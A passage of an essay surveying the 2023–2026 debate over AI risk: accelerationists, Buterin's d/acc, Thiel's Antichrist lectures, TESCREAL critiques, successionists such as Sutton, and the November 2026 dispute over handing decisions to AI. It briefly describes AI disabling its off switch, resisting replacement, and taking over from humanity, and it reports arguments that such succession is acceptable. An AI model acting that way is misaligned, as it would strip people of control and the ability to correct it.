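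The first name on Andreessen's list of patron saints is Based Beff Jezos. According to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Jezos is the online persona of a former Google engineer who claims to have founded "effective accelerationism" and calls it a "meta-religion". The short form, e/acc, is a joke at the expense of effective altruism.

Accelerationists call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, whether they want a worldwide ban or just want a company to run some tests before a release. A "doomer" makes a forecast, while a decel supports a policy, and someone can do either without the other. Gary Marcus is a decel but not a doomer. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and argued in 2026 that AI is not going to kill everyone, but in 2023 he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause and urged the Senate to require a safety review before release,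 like the one for new drugs. Dario Amodei has a doomer's forecast, having said in 2025 that there was about a 25 percent chance of AI going really badly, but he does an accelerationist's work as head of Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful AI systems in the world.

### Replies from people who like technology

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had recently interviewed Andreessen, replied to the first essay in June 2023. He agreed that regulation often does harm, that people exaggerate the dangers of misinformation and inequality, and that it would be bad for China to pull ahead. But he objected that Andreessen had called his opponents cultists and questioned their motives without addressing the worry that people might fail to control systems as capable as themselves.

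Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, tried to explain the omission in "The Dial of Progress", from the same month. He guessed that Andreessen and others picture a single dial running from stagnation to progress. On that view, asking for caution about AI also means holding back housing, energy and medicine, so supporters of progress can't concede anything. Mowshowitz himself wants faster progress in nearly everything except the most advanced AI. He is speculating about other people's thinking, but his account does explain why Andreessen would put AI safety researchers and advocates of de-growth on the same list.

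Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published the fullest reply, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), six weeks after the manifesto. He begins by agreeing with much of the manifesto. A chart of life expectancy over the past century shows the effects of both world wars, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. Buterin therefore argues that delaying technology by even a decade does great harm, and he thinks American drug regulators are far too slow. He also mentions the forced sterilizations that fear of overpopulation led to, and says he makes any argument for slowing down "with a heavy heart".

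Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about whether progress corrects itself. One generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but only because people decide to fix it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on a treaty. Solar panels became cheap after decades of public funding and work by people worried about the climate. Buterin says that no "techno-capital machine" achieved these things by itself.

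Buterin then argues that AI is a different kind of thing from the inventions that past pessimists were wrong about. He agrees with Andreessen about the telephone, the aeroplane and the printing press. But he thinks that AI may be a new type of mind that could overtake our own, which puts it in a much smaller group, with the origin of life and the time when humans surpassed the other apes. We can learn little about events like those from false alarms about telephones. The Luddite label raised the same problem of which past cases to count, and Buterin's choice is open to dispute too. A sceptic can say that language models are much more like the printing press than like a new species, but that dispute is at least about AI rather than about pessimism.

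Buterin also worries about AI that stays under human control. Large empires used to leave some freedom at their edges because rulers could not watch everyone. With AI reading the surveillance data, a very small group might be able to keep control of a whole country indefinitely. For the same reason, he distrusts safety plans that give a few people great power in secret, citing the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

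His alternative is "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Some technologies make it easier to attack people, and others make it easier to protect them. Society should speed up the second kind and discourage the first. Buterin's examples include:

- air filters, ultraviolet lamps and quick local vaccine production, which make pandemics harder to start, whether natural or engineered;
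- secure phones and cryptography, which protect people without a central authority;
- internet service and supplies that would survive a war.

He compares the result to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it to stay free without a strong central government.

Andreessen agrees with some of Buterin's argument. In his June essay, he called for a major effort to use AI for defence against hackers, terrorists and disease. But he trusts competition to choose which technologies to develop, while Buterin says that maximizing profit won't pick the right ones on its own. Buterin admits that many technologies can serve both defence and attack.

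The larger gap in Buterin's plan is that smog, acid rain and ozone loss did their damage slowly and visibly and left people alive to negotiate treaties, while a hostile superintelligence, by his own account, might not. Defensive technology would have to be in place before the danger appeared, and someone would have to hold back dangerous systems in the meantime. Defensive technology would also help much more against an AI that released a virus than against one that ran the vaccine factories. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, values Buterin's essay for combining ideas usually thought to conflict.

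### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei has argued both sides at length. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he estimated that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. He was more careful than Andreessen about how this would happen, listing things that intelligence can't speed up, such as cell growth and clinical trials. He said he usually talks about risks because they stand between humanity and this future, and because markets will deliver many of the benefits without his help.

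"The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) is about the risks: AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, terrorists who use AI to kill on a huge scale, governments or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment, and unforeseen side effects. Amodei wants laws that make AI companies disclose more about their systems, and limits on selling advanced chips to China. He thinks stopping AI altogether is impossible, because if one company or country stopped, others would continue.

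The two essays cover both sides of the calculation about delay. If Amodei is right about medicine, a great many people will die for each year of waiting, but waiting might save more people if he is right about the dangers. He thinks others would carry on anyway, which is a claim about *r*, and this is why he builds AI instead of asking everyone to stop. It's also a convenient view for the head of an AI company. MIRI shares most of his worries but wants an international agreement so that nobody carries on, and the strength of his case depends largely on whether such an agreement is possible.

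### Optimism as a credential

Buterin, Patel, Mowshowitz and Amodei all emphasize that they like progress. They want more nuclear power, more new drugs and more growth, which is good evidence against the charge that fear of AI comes from general pessimism. It is also hard to describe them as part of a campaign against technology.

Declaring one's optimism becomes a problem, though, if people have to do it to be heard. Someone who hates smartphones and thinks civilization has declined since 1910 could still be right about AI. In his second essay, Amodei warns readers against "doomerism", which he describes partly as thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. This is a milder form of the charge Andreessen had made against people like Amodei. People who think disaster is likely can't honestly claim to be optimistic about AI, however cheerful they are otherwise, and the label "doomerism"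 excludes them from the discussion.

"Optimism" can also mean either expecting technology to advance or thinking that its advance is good. *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, draws this distinction while endorsing the manifesto's enthusiasm. AI safety researchers tend to be optimists in the first sense, often more so than their critics, and this is why they worry. Buterin's reply works best where it doesn't depend on his own optimism. His claim that AI belongs in the same category as the origin of life, not the telephone, would be just as strong, or just as weak, coming from a pessimist.

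### What Andreessen has argued and funded since

In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, a May 2026 podcast (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), Andreessen still expects AI's long-term effects to be overwhelmingly positive, despite growing public fear. He has become more cautious about how fast change will come. In 2023 he wrote that we were "poised for an intelligence takeoff", but in *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (a16z, 2026) he says change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because a world of eight billion people is messy. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he names regulation, policy and infrastructure as some of the biggest barriers to progress.

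This weakens the murder argument. If hospitals, regulators and power lines are what hold the benefits back, delaying a new model by a year delays the cures by less than a year, and *L* × *d* is smaller than he implied in 2023. He could consistently reply that slow regulators are also guilty, but then AI safety researchers are responsible for only a small part of the delay.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network started in August 2025 with about $100 million and favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First,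 has substantial backing from Anthropic and favors stronger safeguards.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's main AI safety law. He ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money may have helped defeat Bores without doing much harm to his cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The investigation also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

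Leading the Future did worse in the November general election, where it spent most of its money on safe seats. Stan reports that its largest spending on a competitive race, $4.8 million from two linked groups, went to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together and found that they had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. AI groups spent only about $79 million on House and Senate races in the whole cycle, so much of that record belongs to the cryptocurrency industry. Leading the Future finished with a little over $20 million in the bank. Altman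 had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Andreessen's manifesto listed regulatory capture among its enemies. Three years later he was spending money to influence who will write the rules for an industry he invests in, and Anthropic was doing the same on the opposing side.

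## Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures and the dispute over who is anti-human

Andreessen put the precautionary principle on a list of enemies. Peter Thiel, another venture capitalist, went further and linked people who call for caution to the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before it ends. Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which sells surveillance and data-analysis software to governments, and he funded J.D. Vance's Senate campaign. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures about the Antichrist in San Francisco, where he said that in this century the Antichrist would be someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky.

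### The lectures

Thiel spoke for the ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry. Tickets cost $200 and the organisers allowed no recordings, according to *Greta Thunberg is the Antichrist?* (Dolgert, 2026). Someone recorded the lectures anyway, and the material reached several newspapers. Reason, a libertarian magazine, published one of the fullest accounts, *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), which agrees with a good deal of what Thiel said.

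Thiel's political argument starts from a claim he has made since 2011, that technological progress has slowed since the 1970s and the economy has stagnated as a result. The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* is entirely about this claim. He thinks a society without growth becomes dangerous because one group can gain only at another's expense. *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that lists the premises of his reasoning, adds that AI looks like the only source of technological growth in the near future. On this reasoning, people should accept more risk from new technology than they now do.

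Thiel then argues that fear of catastrophe leads to tyranny. In the seventeenth or eighteenth century, he said, the Antichrist would have been a Dr. Strangelove, a scientist doing evil and crazy things, but nobody could win the world over that way today. A would-be ruler would instead talk constantly about Armageddon, meaning nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change or AI, and would offer "peace and safety", a phrase from the apostle Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Because these dangers cross borders, frightened people would accept a world government. Seen & Unseen's *Peter Thiel and Antichrist* traces the idea to his use of *One World or None*, a 1946 film that urged the nations to unite because of the atomic bomb. Arc quotes Thiel as saying that the choice between one world and none is the same as that between "antichrist or Armageddon".

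In his first lecture, on 15 September, Thiel said the modern Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". SpaceDaily quotes him as adding, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate campaigner, and Yudkowsky. In the second lecture he called the two of them and Nick Bostrom "legionnaires" of the Antichrist who argue for a world government. Arc also lists Marc Andreessen as a suspect, but Thiel mentioned him only to rule him out, joking that the Antichrist is popular.

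Thiel thinks parts of the machinery of a world state already exist. He pointed to tax treaties, financial surveillance, sanctions and the SWIFT network, which banks use to process international payments, and complained that it has become hard to hide one's money. His evidence is therefore mostly about how governments tax the rich, and none of these measures came from people worried about AI.

### The theology

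Thiel's theology relies on the *katechon*, a figure in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians who holds the Antichrist back. He said that the United States was the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver objected. His *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025) traces the figure to archaic religion before Christianity. In an earlier article, he argued that René Girard, the philosopher who mentored Thiel at Stanford, relied on sincere faith to restrain evil and saw great danger in a new union of church and state.

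Yudkowsky himself replied to the theology but not the politics. He said that authorities from several denominations had found Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* quotes his reply from The Washington Post.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, makes a better objection, that if the people who want to regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss with them in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Lichtenberg also notes that the Antichrist closely resembles everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments. Thiel's defenders can answer that he regards the "legionnaires" as naive rather than wicked. But a warning can be true and still help a tyrant. The Reichstag did burn in 1933, and Hitler used the fire to suspend civil liberties.

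Lichtenberg reads *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a July 2026 essay in First Things by Thiel and his friend Sam Wolfe, as the sharpest version of this attack on regulators, but the essay is milder than that. It is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and his quarrel with the theologian Hans Küng. It mentions AI once, in a list of existential dangers that young people "understand and fear", so in print, at least, Thiel does not treat the danger as imaginary. He and Wolfe think an honest discussion of the apocalypse would give those young people reasons for hope.

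Scott Alexander gave a lecture on the Antichrist at a forecasting conference earlier in 2025 and posted it in October on Astral Codex Ten as *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025). It is a parody that matches the symbols of the Book of Revelation to people and companies in AI. The beast with seven heads is Anthropic, which has seven co-founders, each of whose names can be read as blasphemous in some language. The Antichrist is Andreessen, whose surname sounds like "son of man" and whose firm, a16z, has a name that begins with the first letter of the alphabet and ends with the last. In a mock calculation, Alexander assumes that 1 percent of people have blasphemous names and puts the chance of all seven co-founders having one at one in a hundred trillion.

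The joke works because an interpreter can try many readings of each name. If there are 300 possible readings, each with a 1 percent chance of seeming blasphemous, at least one will work for a given name about 95 percent of the time, and for all seven names about 70 percent of the time. Anyone with that much freedom to interpret can find the Antichrist among people they already dislike. Alexander's serious point is about what he calls chronocentrism, the tendency to think one's own era uniquely important, which led people to identify Napoleon and Saddam Hussein as the Antichrist. The lecture then makes an exception for the present, because if AI is about to transform the world, people really are living at the climax of history.

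### Does reducing AI risk need a world state?

Alexander's parody does not refute Thiel's political argument, which can be made without the Bible. The argument is that the only reliable protection against a technology that could kill everyone is a worldwide power able to stop anyone from building it, and that such a power would be worse than the technology, or nearly as bad. Lonsdale, a friend and former colleague of Thiel's, gives a sympathetic reading in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, in which the danger is a one-world state devoted to total "safety".

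Some AI safety writers have given Thiel reason to think this. In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," Bostrom asked what would happen if an invention made it easy for a few people to destroy civilization, and concluded that stability might then require very effective preventive policing and global governance. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book suggests making it illegal to keep nine of the best computer chips of 2024 in a garage unless an international authority is monitoring them.

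Most proposals for reducing AI risk ask for much less than a world state. A single country, or a state within it, can pass laws that make companies liable for harm or require them to disclose their safety tests. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that calls for a coordinated slowdown split the industry in September 2026. The question then was whether competitors would agree to wait. Even a full international ban on training the largest systems would be a treaty about one activity, while a state collects taxes, runs courts and police, and makes law on any subject.

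Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent, and *One World or None* was wrong about them. The nations did not unite, and 80 years later nobody has fought a nuclear war. Instead, the world has had rival alliances, deterrence, telephone hotlines and the Nonproliferation Treaty, which relies on inspectors from an agency with no army. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it now. Max More counted the spread of nuclear weapons as a failure of control, and it was a partial one. But Thiel's choice between Antichrist and Armageddon leaves out the untidy arrangement the world got. He could reply that the arrangement has depended on luck, as the Cuban missile crisis showed, but that would be an argument for stronger controls, the opposite of what he wants.

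AI is easier to control than uranium in one way, because the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories and training the largest systems takes enormous buildings that are hard to hide. A few governments could therefore agree on a limit and check it. But AI is harder to control in another way, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer chips. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and better methods cut that number by two thirds each year, someone could build it with about 1,200 chips after four years and about 15 after eight. Fifteen chips would fit in a garage, so inspecting data centres would no longer be enough.

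Thiel's objection gets stronger the longer a ban lasts. It has little force against a pause of a year or two but a good deal against a permanent ban, unless the pause produces a way to make the systems safe. The right to leave a treaty raises the same difficulty. Members of the Nonproliferation Treaty may withdraw on three months' notice, which protects them from being ruled by it, but North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An agreement that no one could leave would protect people better from AI but give them less protection from the agreement itself.

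The people Thiel calls legionnaires knew about the danger of world government before he lectured on it. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists both a "misguided world government" that stops technological progress and a repressive global regime among the ways humanity could lose its future. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited a book on global catastrophes with a chapter on totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last a thousand more. He also warned, as Thiel later did in his Antichrist lectures, that fear of other catastrophes could help bring such a government about.

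People can compare the two dangers once each has a probability. If a treaty would lower the chance of extinction by two percentage points, and lasting tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, the treaty is worth having unless it raises the chance of lasting tyranny by more than four points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the limit is two points. Thiel gives no such figures, so his listeners cannot tell whether he thinks the risk from AI is small, or large but worth accepting.

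Thiel also has to consider what happens without any agreement. If the first country or company to build a superintelligence could overpower everyone else, an unregulated race would be the quickest way to a single world power. The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* argues that the checklist of apocalypse, control and surveillance describes Thiel himself. This is partly an insult, but a world state would buy products like Palantir's. Thiel half admits this in the transcripts, saying that companies like PayPal and Palantir try to offer alternatives and "get partially co-opted".

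The stagnation premise is also weaker than it looks. If rules and timidity have held back energy, housing and medicine, governments could loosen those rules without speeding up the most advanced AI, as Zvi Mowshowitz wants them to. Thiel told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that AI was roughly as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, and might not end the stagnation. If he is right, AI would hardly justify a large risk of catastrophe, though it would also be unlikely to pose one.

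### TESCREAL

Thiel thinks AI safety researchers want to stop science. Critics on the left think they love technology too much. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, and Émile Torres, who had attacked Pinker's chapter, set out that case in a 2024 paper called "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym covers seven movements:

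- transhumanism, which hopes to use technology to improve human bodies and minds;
- Extropianism, the movement around Max More's institute;
- singularitarianism, which looks forward to superintelligence;
- cosmism, which hopes that people and machines will merge and spread through space;
- Rationalism, the community around Yudkowsky's LessWrong;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future.

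Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and ideas, and that they all descend from twentieth-century eugenics, which sought to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. According to Gebru and Torres, his successors continued to rank people by intelligence and dream of a perfected species, and those beliefs motivate the race to build AI that can do everything, along with much of its funding. Meanwhile, they argue, AI harms people who are already badly off. They trace both the warnings of extinction and the promises of utopia to the same beliefs.

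Some of the evidence is embarrassing for Bostrom. His 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, although he thought other developments would overtake such a slow process. In 2023 he apologised for a 1990s email in which he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes a similar criticism of Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, which puts a peaceful, fair and sustainable society without much new technology in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Grba also points out that the definition protects "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. This is a good criticism, because if machines killed everyone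 and went on to flourish, Bostrom's wording would leave room to doubt whether a catastrophe had occurred. But most people who warn about AI simply do not want eight billion people to die.

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied to an early version of the argument in 2023. They said that it treats a loose collection of people as a conspiracy and leaves out the tradition's left wing, including the Marxist biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Ozy Brennan objected in *Asterisk* magazine in 2024 that the label groups together very different movements. The historical record supports these critics on one point, since the Extropians, supposed ancestors of today's warnings, were among the first opponents of such warnings when they argued against Bill Joy's in 2000. The label also fits Thiel, and Dolgert applies it to him. Because it covers both Thiel and his candidates for Antichrist,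 it cannot explain why he wants to build AI quickly and they want to stop.

The origin of the warnings also has no bearing on whether a system with the wrong goals would disable its off switch. But Gebru and Torres have a separate argument, which doesn't depend on that origin. They argue that engineers test a product against its intended use, and a system meant to do everything has no defined use to test against. They recommend building systems with narrow, stated purposes. Yudkowsky would agree with much of that. The two sides disagree about which harms matter most and whether machines will soon be as capable as he expects, but both want companies to stop trying to build a general intelligence.

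### Yudkowsky the transhumanist

Yudkowsky is the favourite example of people who explain fear of AI by temperament, but his biography fits that explanation badly. As a teenager he wrote enthusiastically about the coming singularity, the point at which machines would begin to improve themselves beyond human understanding. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, intending it to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* notes that Thiel was one of its early funders, yet Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that he now likens the Antichrist to Yudkowsky.

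In the early 2000s Yudkowsky became convinced that a superintelligence would not be kind by default, and the institute began working on how to make one safe. His other hopes did not change. In a 2007 essay he described transhumanism as humanism without special cases. He argued that if it is good to save a child from an oncoming train and to cure a sick 45-year-old, it would also be good to cure a sick 120-year-old, because life does not stop being worth having at a certain age. He has signed up to have his body frozen in case future doctors can revive him. Even his 2023 call for a worldwide ban on large training runs made an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology and medicine, and he has since argued for using biotechnology to make people more intelligent.

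Yudkowsky is not gloomy about technology in general, and he was hopeful about AI until an argument changed his mind. His critics can fairly say that his estimate of the risk of disaster has stayed very high while AI has developed in ways he did not foresee, through programs that learn from human writing and mostly do as people ask. That would be a complaint about how he responds to evidence, not about a belief in decline, and he could answer it with evidence. His history also contradicts Thiel's description of him as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and Thiel was well placed to know that because he had funded some of Yudkowsky's work.

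### People who would welcome successors

Accelerationists often accuse those who want to slow AI of being against humanity, but some of the people who want to build it quickly have said that humanity need not survive. In the best-known example, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called it "speciesist" to protect human beings from being replaced by digital minds. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI* adds that he called such efforts "sentimental nonsense". The story is second-hand, from people who heard the argument, including Max Tegmark and Elon Musk. Musk has said the argument helped push him to co-found OpenAI. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* repeats Tegmark's account, in which Page said that digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that it would be wrong to restrain it.

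Richard Sutton helped invent reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding it, and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In 2015 he imagined that everything fails and AI kills everyone, and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". In an essay in *The Wall Street Journal*, the journalist David A. Price called people like him "cheerful apocalyptics". Price also wrote that their position is niche. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* summarises the essay.

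In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Sutton argues that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably take over. His reasons are that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He says we can choose whether to regard these successors as our children and be proud of them. He does not mean today's chatbots, which he thinks have no real goals. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* calls that view of chatbots absurd.

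The last three steps closely resemble the case for AI risk. Sutton and Yudkowsky could agree on nearly all the facts and still disagree about whether succession would be a loss. Thiel's lectures bear on the first step, because Sutton thinks nobody can prevent succession as long as humanity has no way of making decisions together. Someone who opposes both world government and replacement by machines needs states to cooperate without forming a single government, and Thiel's lectures leave no room for that.

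Successionists differ about how much they would give up. *AI 161 Part 2* quotes a social media exchange in which Michael Druggan, who wants humanity to "pass the torch", called someone selfish for preferring that their child should live. He then explained that in his ideal future people coexist peacefully with superintelligence, and that extinction is not good in itself but the value of superintelligence makes the risk worth taking. His position is less extreme than it first appears, but it would still put other people's children at risk.

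Thiel's own position is ambiguous. In the June 2025 interview, Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it and asked again, more plainly, whether the human race should survive. Thiel said yes, and added that he would also like people to solve their problems radically. He then described the transhumanist hope of turning the natural body into an immortal one, and complained that it did not go far enough because it left out the soul.

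Critics treated Thiel's pause as a confession, but it is weak evidence of one. He did say yes, and a man who hopes to become immortal may be unsure what counts as the human race. A reader of Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love*, Mike Brock's critical essay on the interview, asked why humanity's mere existence should matter more than its ability to think through complex problems. Still, the pause is awkward for a man who calls others agents of the Antichrist, since Yudkowsky, the supposed enemy of mankind, has never had trouble with the question.

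Neither side's accusation of anti-humanism is true of everyone in the other camp. Andreessen calls technology pro-human and has never asked people to make way for machines. Most AI safety researchers want neither a world state nor a race of perfected beings. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by an advocate of strict limits on AI, says there is good reason to be "profoundly pessimistic" about where the present course leads, because people will lose control to machines or give it to them. This pessimism is about a policy, which the essay argues should change so that people stay in charge.

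### The quarrel of November 2026

Thiel had said that people who worry about AI wanted human rulers to stop the machines. A year after his lectures, they faced nearly the opposite accusation. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 25 November, reported that many people at Anthropic, the company most associated with AI safety, thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent machines. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will do this and in many cases should. Mills also described an old slide that came out in a lawsuit and summed up the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

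The argument for handing decisions to machines starts from self-driving cars. If they kill fewer people than human drivers do, insisting on human drivers means more deaths. The same reasoning would apply to any decision that a machine could be shown to make better, including in medicine or disaster planning, and at some point refusing would look unethical. Mills listed occasions when Dario Amodei had said something like this. In February 2026 Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn matters over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

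Rivals objected without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the belief in a handover a "silent consensus." He told Axios that it was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though they don't always think a handover would be good. Someone who predicts that people will lose control to machines may be predicting what they most fear, as in *Keep The Future Human*.

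Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Axios that Amodei had often argued in public for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often desirable.

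The distinction between handing AI a task and handing it government is sound, and the Axios headline about "surrendering human free will" had blurred it. A passenger in a driverless car can still vote. But several of the quoted remarks fall between the two. In "Machines of Loving Grace" Amodei raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources, perhaps by values derived from human ones. He had also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deployed them first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

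Whether people could reverse a decision is a better test than how big the decision is. A city can ban driverless cars next year if they turn out to be dangerous. A government that had let AI run its army, courts and tax system for twenty years might have nobody left who knew how to do the work, and the systems might resist being replaced. Each step toward that point could be reasonable on its own. If a machine makes one mistake in a hundred where a person makes five, it is the better choice for any single case that someone can review. But if every hospital and ministry uses the same machine, they will all make the same mistakes, and fewer people will be able to notice.

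Every company in the dispute had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic had gone public the week before Amodei's post, and its shares fell below their first-day price on the day he published it. Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him. The complaint also applies to Anthropic. Amodei wrote that it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself. Handing that work over to AI would be the hardest handover to reverse, yet Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September and is already speeding up work on the next model.

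## The charge in the US government, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025 the charge came mostly from writers, investors and think tanks. Then officials in Donald Trump's second administration took it up. At first they complained that people who worried about AI were too timid, but by September 2026 Trump was calling the worry a hoax. The White House also accused Anthropic of frightening people about AI, a year before the company's rivals accused it of wanting to hand power to machines.

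### Vance in Paris

Governments held the first summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023. When the series reached Paris in February 2025, the hosts renamed it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", that people at such conferences tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that Europeans should look ahead with optimism (transcript in Factba.se, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

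Vance's version of the charge was mild. He attributed caution to attitude and did not discuss the dangers that worried cautious people. His own reasons for opposing heavy regulation were economic. He thought it could kill an industry that might matter as much as the steam engine, and he said that European privacy law already burdened small firms with endless legal costs. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised him for rejecting rules based on the precautionary principle.

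Vance also said that demands for the most aggressive regulation very often came from companies that already had an advantage. When a "massive incumbent" wants safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. Andreessen had raised the same suspicion in 2023. Officials can usually answer this sensible question by reading the proposed rule.

Vance accepted that AI could be dangerous. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, recalls that on the same trip Vance compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, a weapon that is dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse but not loss of control, since a sword has no goals. In May 2025 Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States might have to pause, he worried that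 China would not. That concern is about what a pause would achieve, not about the temperament of people who fear AI.

The government's actions were also milder than the speech. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July, kept some of the safety work. Although the plan was mostly about removing obstacles to building AI, it recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, and tests of the most advanced models for national security risks.

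### Clark and Sacks

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave a talk at a conference in Berkeley in the autumn of 2025 and published it on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). The talk began with a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. Clark said that with AI, people have turned on the light and found real creatures.

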